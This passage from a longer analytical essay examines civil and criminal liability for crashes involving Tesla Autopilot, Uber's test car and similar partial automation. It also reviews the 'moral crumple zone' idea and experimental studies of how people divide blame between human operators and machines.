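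Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Special Verdict Form* (2024) nevertheless had spaces for the percentages of fault of Caltrans, Tesla and Huang. It also had a question about whether the Model X was as safe as consumers would expect, including when a driver misused it in a foreseeable way. Caltrans therefore had a reason to blame Tesla, which was no longer there to defend itself. The jury stopped at the third question and left the percentages blank, apparently because it found that Caltrans had not known of the danger long enough to protect against it.

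### What the driver heard

Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his 2014 Model S hit a fire truck on a California highway at about 70 mph. His brother, in the passenger seat, was seriously hurt. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla's marketing had led Mendoza Martinez to think the car would drive itself. Tesla said he had ignored the manual and the warnings in the car.

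Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California ruled on those allegations in May 2025, in *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc*. Tesla had asked for judgment on the pleadings, so he had to assume the complaint was true and decide whether the claims could succeed. He held that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading", especially given the allegations that Tesla employees had worried about it and that German regulators had asked for a different name.

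Chhabria also allowed claims based on Musk's 2016 statements that autonomy was "basically a solved problem" and that Autopilot probably drove better than a person. The car was two years older than those statements, but Tesla could update its software remotely. Predictions do not usually count as fraud, but Chhabria thought Musk's could, because a buyer might reasonably believe that the head of a car company had special knowledge of what its cars would soon do.

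The plaintiffs still had a serious problem with reliance. The complaint identified only the name as something Mendoza had relied on, and Chhabria required evidence that Mendoza had relied on any other statement they wanted to use. The judge would not treat six years of remarks as a single advertising message, because the technology had changed so much that a statement might be misleading in one year and accurate in another. He dismissed the claim that Tesla had concealed the system's limits, but let the plaintiffs amend it.

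The parties settled before a jury could hear any of this. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report from 3 September, attributes the settlement to Chhabria's ruling that the name was misleading. But Chhabria had found only that the name was plausibly misleading, on facts not yet proved. The settlement came about 16 months after the ruling, and the *Benavides* verdict in between may have given Tesla a stronger reason to settle.

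Hsu's trial shows how hard reliance can be to prove. Her jury heard evidence that Tesla had publicly overstated what Autopilot could do, but Rosen noted that Hsu had seen very little of the marketing. Investors failed with a similar complaint in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that federal appeals judges read Musk's statements as claiming that a driver with the technology was safer than one without it. That is a much more modest claim than saying the car needs no driver.

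These claims suit drivers better than bystanders, because bystanders have usually not relied on anything the company said, as in *Benavides*. A driver may have relied on the advertising, but she then has to explain why she believed it over the warnings on her screen.

### What Tesla knew

Jeremy Banner was the driver killed in the Delray Beach crash. He had set his Model 3's cruise control at 69 mph, 14 mph above the limit, and turned on Autosteer about ten seconds before a truck crossed his path. The car did not brake, and it detected no input from him on the wheel or pedals in the last eight seconds before the crash.

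His estate sued for compensation and later asked to add a claim for punitive damages. It cited eight similar crashes, as well as warnings from the NTSB and NHTSA. The trial judge allowed the claim on the grounds that Tesla had not fixed or properly warned about Autopilot's trouble with cross traffic, had not confined it to suitable roads, and had monitored drivers through the steering wheel instead of with a camera.

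The Florida appeals court reversed that decision in February 2025 in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz, 2025), which Tesla now cites against the *Benavides* award. The court applied the state's manslaughter standard, under which even gross negligence, in its ordinary sense, is not enough for punitive damages. It found no evidence that Tesla knew or should have known that its features were likely to cause death or serious injury. The court called Autopilot state of the art and noted that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. For example, before Banner could use Autosteer, he had to acknowledge a message that it was for highways with a center divider and no cross traffic.

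Kuntz added that Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology that did not exist. This answers the complaint about cross traffic well, but not the other two, because General Motors was already limiting its system to certain roads and a few cars already had cameras that monitored the driver. The opinion is stronger on the legal standard. Kuntz quoted his court's 1988 remark that Florida had "all but eliminated" punitive damages in product cases, and said it was still largely true.

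The ruling makes *Benavides* harder to explain, because Banner's estate had cited much the same government warnings that Judge Bloom later relied on when she let a jury consider punitive damages. The ruling did not decide whether Autopilot was defective or whether the estate should receive compensation.

### A foot on the accelerator

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila in her front room. The driver said the automation was on. Less than a week later, Avila's daughter and son-in-law sued him and Tesla for more than $1 million plus punitive damages, according to *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026).

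The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) supported part of the driver's account. He had engaged Full Self-Driving but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches about the system not being aggressive enough. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause, although the article says it found that the driver, not the software, caused the crash.

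The word "overrode" also doesn't make clear how much control the driver took from the car. Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) compares the case with *Benavides*, where pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control but left the automatic steering on. Full Self-Driving may work differently. To divide the fault in Katy, a jury would need to know what the car was still controlling, what it detected ahead and whether it warned the driver.

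If the driver floored the pedal to go faster, it is hard to see why Tesla should bear much of the loss. The family would have to show that a reasonable design would have limited the acceleration or braked for the end of the road. Tesla could answer that drivers sometimes need full power to escape danger and must be able to override the software. If the driver lost consciousness without warning, he may not have been negligent, and the family's case would depend much more on whether the car should have recognised that nobody was in control. Avila did nothing wrong in either case, so Tesla would have to pay something even if a jury gave it only a small share.

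### Courts outside the United States

In February 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published a guiding case for other courts to follow. Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that drivers remain liable even if they leave the driver's seat while an assistance system is on. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) makes clear that the case concerned criminal liability. A driver can be fully responsible for driving safely without being the only party that owes compensation, so the ruling does not by itself protect a manufacturer from a claim over a defective design.

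In OLG Bamberg's *Zum Widerruf eines im Fernabsatz abgeschlossenen Kaufvertrags über ein Elektro-Fahrzeug* (2025), a German regional appeals court held in December 2025 that faults in a car's digital features, including Autopilot, did not entitle the buyer to cancel the whole purchase. He could cancel only the digital part. The dispute was over a sale, so the ruling offers little guidance on who should pay after a crash. German crash victims also have less reason to sue a manufacturer, because the car's keeper is strictly liable for injuries the car causes and must carry insurance.

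### Why the cases that reach a jury are unusual

Suppose a family suing a company would receive $10 million if it won, and each side would spend $1 million on a trial. If both sides think the family has a 30% chance, the family expects to net $2 million at trial and the company expects to lose $4 million, so any settlement between those figures is better for both. But if the family thinks its chance is 60% and the company thinks it is 20%, the family will want at least $5 million and the company will offer at most $3 million. They go to trial because they disagree, so uncertain cases make up a larger share of trials than of all disputes.

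A company facing many similar lawsuits has other reasons to choose carefully, because a victory may discourage other plaintiffs and a defeat gives them evidence and a damages figure to aim for. About a month before Hsu's trial, Tesla offered her $10,000. Rosen called the offer unreasonable because both sides knew she had already spent many times that amount. Rosen thought Tesla had made it so it could charge her for its experts if it won. The experts' fees came to about $209,000. Tesla appears to have been fairly confident of winning, although Rosen did not think it saw victory as certain.

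Tesla won two of the three trials described so far, but it would not necessarily win two-thirds of all such cases. The settlements do not help correct that estimate, because nobody outside the cases knows whether Tesla paid a large sum or just enough to avoid the cost of a trial. Legal rulings are more useful, since they do not depend on whether a case is typical. *Banner* makes punitive damages difficult to obtain in Florida's courts, and *Mendoza* gives future plaintiffs an argument about the name "Autopilot".

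Almost all the cases in the sample also involve one company, Tesla. Tesla learns of most reported crashes from data its cars transmit, so a family suing it can often find out whether the automation was on. A family whose relative died in a crash involving another make may never learn that they could sue the manufacturer.

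## Criminal charges against human operators

In the best-known criminal cases over supervised automation, prosecutors have charged only the person who was supposed to be monitoring the system. A criminal jury, unlike a civil one, cannot assign part of the fault to a company that is not on trial, so a company faces punishment only if a prosecutor charges it too.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

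A prosecutor must meet a higher standard of proof than a civil plaintiff and usually has to show that the defendant had a guilty state of mind. Ordinary carelessness is enough to make a driver pay damages, but serious homicide charges generally require something worse. Under definitions common in American states, a person is reckless if she knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it. She is criminally negligent if she fails to notice such a risk and her failure is a gross departure from what a reasonable person would have done.

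Suppose the courier in the earlier example had died. The driver was careless to look down briefly to change her destination, but a jury could easily doubt that this was gross negligence. If she had been watching a film for ten minutes, criminal negligence would be much easier to prove. If the car had also warned her three times and she had kept watching, a prosecutor could argue that she knew the risk and was reckless. A manufacturer's safety alerts therefore also produce evidence against drivers who ignore them.

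Evidence of an operator's state of mind is fairly easy to collect, because police can get her phone records, a blood test and perhaps video from inside the car. Inside a company, one engineer may decide how the software classifies pedestrians, another may limit its emergency braking, and a manager may decide that each test car needs only one operator. Each may know only part of the risk. The Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, generally makes a company guilty of a serious crime only if its board or a senior manager took part in the conduct, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. A civil jury in a design defect case avoids most of this difficulty, because it judges the product and does not have to find that any one person knew the full risk.

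### The operator and Uber

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. Because of this possible conflict of interest, Yavapai County reviewed the case instead, according to ABC15's *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation".

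The prosecutor's office gave no reasons for not charging Uber, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The prosecutor may have thought that Uber's conduct was not bad enough to be criminal, or only that she could not prove a guilty state of mind. She made her decision about eight months before the NTSB announced its findings on Uber's safety management, so it was not a judgment on those findings.

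Polk sent the question of whether to charge the operator back to Maricopa County. TribLive reports that she thought the video probably did not depict the crash accurately and recommended that the police seek more evidence. If the footage made the road look darker than it was, an attentive operator could have seen Elaine Herzberg before she becomes visible in the video.

In September 2020, two and a half years after the crash, Maricopa County charged Rafaela Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to Newsday (2023), the authorities said she had been streaming the television show *The Voice* on a phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee. She was not watching the road in either account, but reading work messages is easier to excuse than watching television, and it would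 give Uber a larger part in the distraction.

The prosecution had stronger evidence that Vasquez was inattentive than that her inattention caused Herzberg's death. The NTSB found that Vasquez had looked away from the road for more than a third of the trip, ABC17 News reports. The board also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or slow down. Showing that something is probable is enough in a civil case, but to convict Vasquez of homicide, a jury would have had to be sure that her inattention caused the death.

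Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), unsuccessfully asked the county to drop the case in *Demand For Dismissal*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a different offence, endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness is a more blameworthy state of mind than criminal negligence, but endangerment does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Probation Sentencing Order* (2023) lists the offence as "undesignated", so a court could reclassify it from a felony to a misdemeanor if she completed her probation.

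At the sentencing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer, Albert Morrison, replied that Uber had made a crash a matter of time by sending her out without a second employee. He also told the court that the state government, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg all bore some responsibility, according to 12News. He asked for six months of unsupervised probation, but the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. A civil jury could have assigned each party a percentage of fault, but Herzberg's family had settled with Uber soon after the crash.

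### Gardena

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit another car, killing the two people in it. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving partial automation. (Vasquez's car was a test vehicle with a more ambitious system.)

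Riad first pleaded not guilty but later pleaded no contest to both counts, which alleged gross negligence. The plea meant he accepted a conviction without admitting guilt. He faced more than seven years in prison, but a judge sentenced him to probation in June 2023, as Fortune (2023) reports. CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail* lists the terms as two years of probation, 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service, 100 hours of community service and a "hospital and morgue program". He also had to pay $23,000 in restitution.

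A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. This shows that Riad failed to act, but not why. He may have been looking at something else, or watching the road and waiting for the car to brake, as many of the drivers on the Volvo test track did. A prosecutor could argue that anyone heading for a red light at 74 mph should know to brake, whatever the car seems to be doing. That is a good argument, but it was never tested at trial because Riad took a plea.

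Tesla's recall over driver attention came six months after Riad's sentencing, too late for his lawyer to use.

### Two pending cases

The Philadelphia prosecution is much stronger than either of these because it involves alcohol. The driver, Dimple Patel, faces charges that include homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, involuntary manslaughter and reckless driving, according to FOX 29's *Woman charged with DUI for deadly I-95 crash in March*. If the prosecution's account is right, she decided to drive drunk before BlueCruise could have made her less attentive. To prove the DUI homicide charge, prosecutors do not have to show what she understood about the automation.

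Prosecutors have to show that the driver's drunk driving caused the deaths. Her lawyer, Zak Goldstein, made that point in IMPO's *Philadelphia Woman Driving Partially Automated Mustang Mach-E Charged After Deadly Crash*, before he had seen the criminal complaint. He also said the driving system might have failed. The Truth About Cars' *Drunk Driver Charged With Homicide, Defense Will Blame the Car* suggests this was the first such case in which the defence might rely on that argument.

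The NTSB has since criticized Ford's speed control, which gives Patel's lawyer some material for her defense. The driver ahead of Patel also lost control after avoiding the stopped cars, which suggests that the hazard was difficult even for someone who reacted. The federal ban on using the board's reports applies to civil suits for damages, so it would not by itself keep the criticism of Ford out of a criminal trial. But the same report cites alcohol and distraction as the reasons Patel failed to respond, so her lawyer may not want the jury to read much of it.

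Newsday (2026) reported on 31 March that the case was still pending, with no trial date. No report of a plea or a trial had appeared by early December.

Texas prosecutors moved much faster after the crash in Katy, charging the driver, Michael Butler, with manslaughter on 1 July 2026, 12 days after his Tesla hit Martha Avila's house. In Texas, manslaughter means recklessly causing a death and carries two to 20 years in prison. According to Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*, the charging document alleges that he floored the car to 73 mph in a residential cul-de-sac and that he made his searches about the system being too timid in the weeks before the crash. ABC News reported in *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) that he had not entered a plea by mid-July.

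The searches suggest that the man wanted his car to drive harder, which may help explain why he pressed the pedal. A jury could infer from the speed and the street alone that he knew he might kill someone. But if he passed out, as he told police, he was not consciously ignoring a risk at that moment. The prosecution would then have to show that he had consciously ignored one earlier, for example by driving when he knew he was likely to lose consciousness.

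### China's guiding case

In February 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published a guiding case in which a driver was convicted of dangerous driving although his car had not crashed. The driver, surnamed Wang, had been drinking. He fitted a device that imitated a hand gripping the steering wheel, switched on the Level 2 system and went to sleep in the passenger seat. Police found him after the car stopped in the middle of a road. A court in Zhejiang province convicted him in September 2025 and sentenced him to a short detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan ($574), according to Caixin Global (2026).

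China's Supreme People's Court said that an assistance system "cannot replace the driver as the primary driving subject", The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026) reports. This was the court's first guidance on how to decide criminal liability in cases involving assisted driving, according to MLex's *China 'guiding case' sets criminal liability for intoxicated drivers using assisted driving* (2026). The guiding case was one of five on road safety that the court issued to make rulings more consistent across the country, according to Xinhua.

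In another Chinese case, described by Internet Info Agency (2026), a drunk driver surnamed Duan let his car travel more than 100 km with nobody in control. It stopped in a highway lane, where a rear-end collision injured several people. Duan received a month and a half of detention and the same fine as Wang, and the court also held him liable for compensation.

Both men were drunk and slept through the journey, so neither could plausibly say that the automation had slowly worn down his attention. The court's statement covers every driver, but it is easiest to apply to defendants like these. It is hard to tell from these two cases how a Chinese court would judge a sober driver who looked up two seconds too late.

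### Should operators face charges?

The main argument for prosecution is that the operator accepted a duty on which other people's lives depended. Vasquez was paid to perform that duty. Buyers of Level 2 cars are not paid, but they choose to switch the system on, and picking up a phone is a further choice. A driver who kills someone while texting in an ordinary car can be prosecuted, and it would be odd if switching on a driving aid gave her immunity.

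Experts saw the charges against Riad as a warning to other drivers (The Star, *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up*, 2023). Some drivers have not heeded it. In October 2026 the California Highway Patrol released video of a Tesla hitting one of its patrol cars and injuring two people, and the driver said he had been asleep with self-driving on (Viviani, *Dashcam*, 2026). One crash cannot show that prosecution fails to deter, because nobody can count the drivers who became more attentive because of it.

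A better reason to expect little deterrence is that a driver who stops watching the road already risks her own life. If that risk does not keep her attentive, a small chance of prosecution probably won't either, since she doesn't expect to crash. And someone whose mind has drifted after an hour of uneventful driving is not thinking about penalties.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green applies this reasoning to Vasquez, arguing that her loss of vigilance was inevitable because the car had already completed the same test route 72 times. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's site, similarly asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The article classifies the car as Level 3, but Vasquez did not have a Level 3 driver's freedom to look away, because Uber had hired her to watch an unfinished system the whole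 time.

Green's argument applies better to drivers whose minds wander than to those who choose to watch a television show. Threats of punishment are most likely to deter decisions that people make in advance and with a clear head, such as having a drink before driving, fitting a device to defeat the steering wheel sensor, or putting on something to watch. By that test, prosecuting Wang is easy to justify, as is prosecuting Patel if the evidence holds up. The case against Vasquez is strong if she was watching the show and weaker if she was reading messages from work. Riad's prosecution is the hardest to justify as deterrence, because the braking data cannot show whether the cause was a choice or a lapse.

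Critics also say that prosecuting the operator draws attention away from the system's design. These cases only partly support that claim, since regulators and investigators acted as well as prosecutors. After the Tempe crash, Arizona's governor stopped Uber's tests in the state and the NTSB examined the company at length. China's industry ministry published draft safety standards for automated driving systems the day before the court released its guiding case.

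The criminal courts have heard much less about design. Vasquez and Riad both waived their right to trial, so no jury had to decide whether Uber's missing second operator or Tesla's driver monitoring left reasonable doubt about what caused the deaths. If Patel or Butler goes to trial, the defence will have good reason to raise the car's design with the jury.

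## Why blame falls on the nearest human

After the crashes in Tempe and Gardena, prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat and nobody who had designed or managed the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes a pattern in outcomes like these. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people misattribute responsibility to someone "who had limited control over the behavior of an automated or autonomous system". The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology.

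An operator is a moral crumple zone only if they had limited control over the system and received more blame than that control justifies. The term excludes a careless operator who had full control and a powerless one whom nobody blames.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The backup supply did not help, because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier.

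The operators in the control room had no direct reading of the cooling water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. With alarms going off around them, they decided there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

The operators made the accident much worse by turning off the pumps, but they did not control the instruments that misled them or the valve that jammed. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had kept the reactor running. Yet within a fortnight the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission criticised the plant's management and the design of its control room, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Designers and managers make errors too, but as Elish points out, people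 who speak of human error usually mean the operator's.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the plane lost its automatic protection against stalling. One of the two junior pilots at the controls raised the nose, which is the wrong way to recover from a stall. The other tried to lower it, but neither pilot could feel his colleague's inputs through the controls. The plane's angle eventually became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

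The pilots of Flight 447 had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, and Elish accepts that they should have had the knowledge and time to recover. A good part of the blame was therefore deserved, which makes the crash a less clear example. But the pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft. Airbus also knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. French investigators cited the feedback from the plane's systems and the pilots' training as well as the crew's responses, while American news reports concentrated on the crew.

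Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong sequence, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error as if it had not, so the technician delivered another. The New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake" in its headline. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing anything was wrong, except when patients complained of pain.

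People are most likely to blame an operator soon after a dramatic accident, if the operator could see that something was wrong but was badly placed to fix it. A driver in a partial automation crash usually fits that description. After the Tempe crash, headlines blamed Uber for a few days and then the operator, according to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019). By then the public had seen video of her looking down, but there was no comparable footage of a manager deciding to remove the second operator.

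### Scapegoats, sponges and gaps

A moral crumple zone can form without anyone choosing whom to blame, unlike a scapegoat, whom people choose, often knowing better. Elish's best illustration is the certification of autopilots, which counts an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the autopilot gives the pilot that time and the plane still crashes, then under the terms of the certificate only the pilot can have failed.

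Elish also calls such operators "liability sponges", because they soak up responsibility however small their part was. The term "crumple zone" adds the idea that somebody else benefits. MIT Technology Review mentions a Hong Kong investor who lost more than $20 million through an automated trading platform and blamed the man who had sold it to him. The salesman may have been a liability sponge, or he may have deserved the blame, since a salesman can be at fault for what he promises.

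The responsibility gap is nearly the opposite complaint. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers of a learning machine cannot fully predict what it will do, so there may be nobody we can justly blame when it causes harm. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, summarises the dispute that followed. Sceptics say ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover nearly all of these cases, because we can blame a company for releasing a machine whose behaviour it cannot predict.

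The sceptics seem to be right about the crashes described so far. Uber knew that its software was unfinished, and Tesla knew that drivers were using Autopilot on roads its manual ruled out, so neither case requires a theory in which nobody is responsible. A responsibility gap could still help create a crumple zone, because if no one clearly deserves the blame and the public wants someone to bear it, the operator is the easiest person to find.

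### Does the argument hold up?

Elish's argument rests on the premises that control has moved from the operator to the system and its builders, that responsibility has stayed with the operator, and that this mismatch protects the builders.

Evidence that people monitor reliable machines badly supports the premise about control, but only up to a point. A Level 2 driver can still brake, and the Air France pilots did get full control back, though at a very bad moment. Some operators are also plainly careless, such as a drunk driver who misuses control that no carmaker took from her. Elish can reply that such a person is a crumple zone only for the blame she receives beyond what she deserves. That is fair, but Elish offers no way to measure the excess, so a jury could not use her account to decide whether 67% of the blame was too much for George McGee.

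*Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the ethics of blaming the person in the car, argues that punishing someone for failing to intervene is legitimate as long as we can expect people to foresee the danger and prevent it, but problematic if they typically cannot. This problem is most serious in criminal law, because a conviction is an official statement that someone did wrong, and the state ought to be right about that. By the article's standard, blame is fair where most drivers would avoid the hazard, as they did in the experiments described earlier, but not where a driver had no realistic chance to react.

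The premise about responsibility is easier to defend. American aviation rules have made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft for decades, even as autopilots took over more of the flying. Carmakers have taken similar positions. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* contrasts two crashes from 2016. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Williston, Tesla stressed that customers had to assume "control and responsibility". Both companies then promised software updates to help their cars handle such situations, so both evidently had some control over the result.

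Most of Elish's evidence, however, comes from news coverage, and Elish acknowledges that the article concerns cultural perceptions, not legal liability. The worry is that these perceptions will influence the law through the press and official accident reports, and that people who believe they were at fault will not pursue claims they could have won. The first effect is partly limited in American civil cases, because juries are not allowed to read the NTSB's conclusions. The second seems likely enough, but it can't be measured because there is no count of claims that were never filed.

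The claim that blaming the nearest human protects the builders is the hardest to defend. The jury in *Benavides* put most of the fault on the driver and still left Tesla owing $243 million. Three Mile Island transformed the American nuclear industry even though headlines blamed the plant's operators. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research by Valerie Hans, which found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. They also cite a study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected the developers to pay more. A driver can therefore take most of the blame while the company pays most of the money. Companies seem best protected in the criminal courts, where they have usually not been defendants.

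### When the driver and the car both fail

Experiments can test one part of Elish's idea by holding the facts of an accident constant and changing who was in control. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) did this in five studies. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to monitor the first and correct any mistake. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In the most important scenario, the main driver kept going towards a pedestrian, the second driver failed to swerve, and the pedestrian died.

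In the first study, 786 participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the averages of the two ratings combined.

| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
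| Machine | Human (as in a Level 2 car) | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

Participants blamed the human more than the machine in both cars that paired a human with a machine. They blamed a human supervising a machine about as much as one supervising another human, but they blamed the machine about ten points less when its supervisor was a person than when its supervisor was another machine. In this experiment, the gap therefore came from less blame for the machine, rather than more for the human.

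That distinction would disappear in a courtroom where the shares of fault must add up to 100%. Converting the ratings in the Level 2 row into shares gives the human 56%. If the machine had received the 67.5 it got when paired with another machine, the human's share would have been 52%. Real jurors do not calculate fault this way, but the example shows how leniency towards one party can increase the other's share of fault.

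When only one driver made a mistake, the leniency toward the machine disappeared. Participants gave a blame rating of 86.9 to a human who wrongly swerved into a pedestrian and 83.9 to a machine that did the same. The presence of a driver should therefore help a company much less when its car steers into danger than when its car fails to brake.

Awad and Levine conclude that juries will tend to absolve carmakers when both car and driver fail, and that federal safety standards may be needed to compensate. Their later results make this less worrying. In each of the first two studies, participants gave the human about 17 points more blame than the machine. In the fifth study, which showed realistic newspaper articles to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was 2.6 points. That difference was still statistically significant and ran in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic groups,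 but a day of expert testimony could easily erase it.

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) seem to have found the reverse in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people read about crashes caused by either a human driver or an automated one. Overall, they blamed the automated driver more, though they blamed both kinds of driver less in harder situations. The differences were small, and in the second study the result for simple situations was inconclusive.

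The two findings are compatible because they cover different situations. Franklin and colleagues gave each car only one driver, so participants compared a machine acting alone with a human acting alone. Awad and Levine's main result concerns a machine and a human who fail together. They also tested cars with a single driver, and the human and the machine received almost exactly the same rating, about 76. Adding a human supervisor lowered the machine's rating to 59.5. People may judge a machine acting alone at least as harshly as a person, but judge it less harshly when they can also blame a human.

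The reason for this is unclear. Participants in the driving studies did not think the machine was less competent than the human, so low expectations do not explain their leniency toward the machine. Franklin and colleagues found that people expected automated drivers to make slightly more mistakes than human drivers but still blamed them more, perhaps because people hold machines to a higher standard.

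### Blame for people who could not have helped

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues asked 250 people whether the human had a fair chance to intervene, a question that none of the experiments above addressed. Each participant read about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time, then encountered an unfamiliar situation and signalled the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying full attention, choosing a podcast, reading the news, or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday.

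Participants understood that distraction made the driver less aware and less able to avoid the crash, but this had no detectable effect on how much they blamed the driver. They blamed a driver who was daydreaming about as much as one who had chosen to look at a screen. The researchers estimated that participants held the manufacturer more than 50 points less responsible than the driver on a 100-point scale.

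This is the most direct evidence for Elish's claim, since the participants recognised the driver's lack of control and still blamed the driver. But they had read much about the driver and almost nothing about the manufacturer. Participants who raised shortcomings in the car's design unprompted tended to assign more responsibility to the manufacturer and less to the driver. The jury in *Benavides* heard weeks of evidence about such shortcomings.

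Across two experiments, *In the loop, out of sync* asked 780 people to read about a hospital's AI system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. They blamed the nurse about equally whether the system needed her approval for each decision or only allowed her to step in when necessary. They blamed her far less if she had no role once it was running. The second experiment also varied the quality of the design. Some participants read that the system did not reliably respond to the things that matter morally, or that nobody properly understood it. They blamed the hospital's board and its IT staff more, but did not blame the nurse any less.

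That result helps reconcile Elish with the large verdicts against companies. Evidence of bad design can lead people to blame the company without excusing the operator. For a hospital or a carmaker, it also means that having a formal supervisor changes how people see an accident, even if her supervision was never likely to work.

### Doctors who overrule an AI

Unlike a driver with two seconds to react, a doctor usually has time to think, and she has the training and authority to reject the machine's advice. Even so, the machine's presence may change how others judge her.

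In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had consulted an AI system about treatment and whose patient then came to harm. The system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged accepting nonstandard advice about as reasonable as rejecting it, although legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed such advice would expose themselves to lawsuits. When the advice was standard, participants thought it more reasonable to accept it.

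Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it.

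The Americans rated a doctor who gave the standard dose of chemotherapy 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness if the AI had recommended that dose, but 5.03 if it had recommended something else. The treatment and the harm were the same in both cases, so the AI's advice slightly changed what people thought a careful doctor would do.

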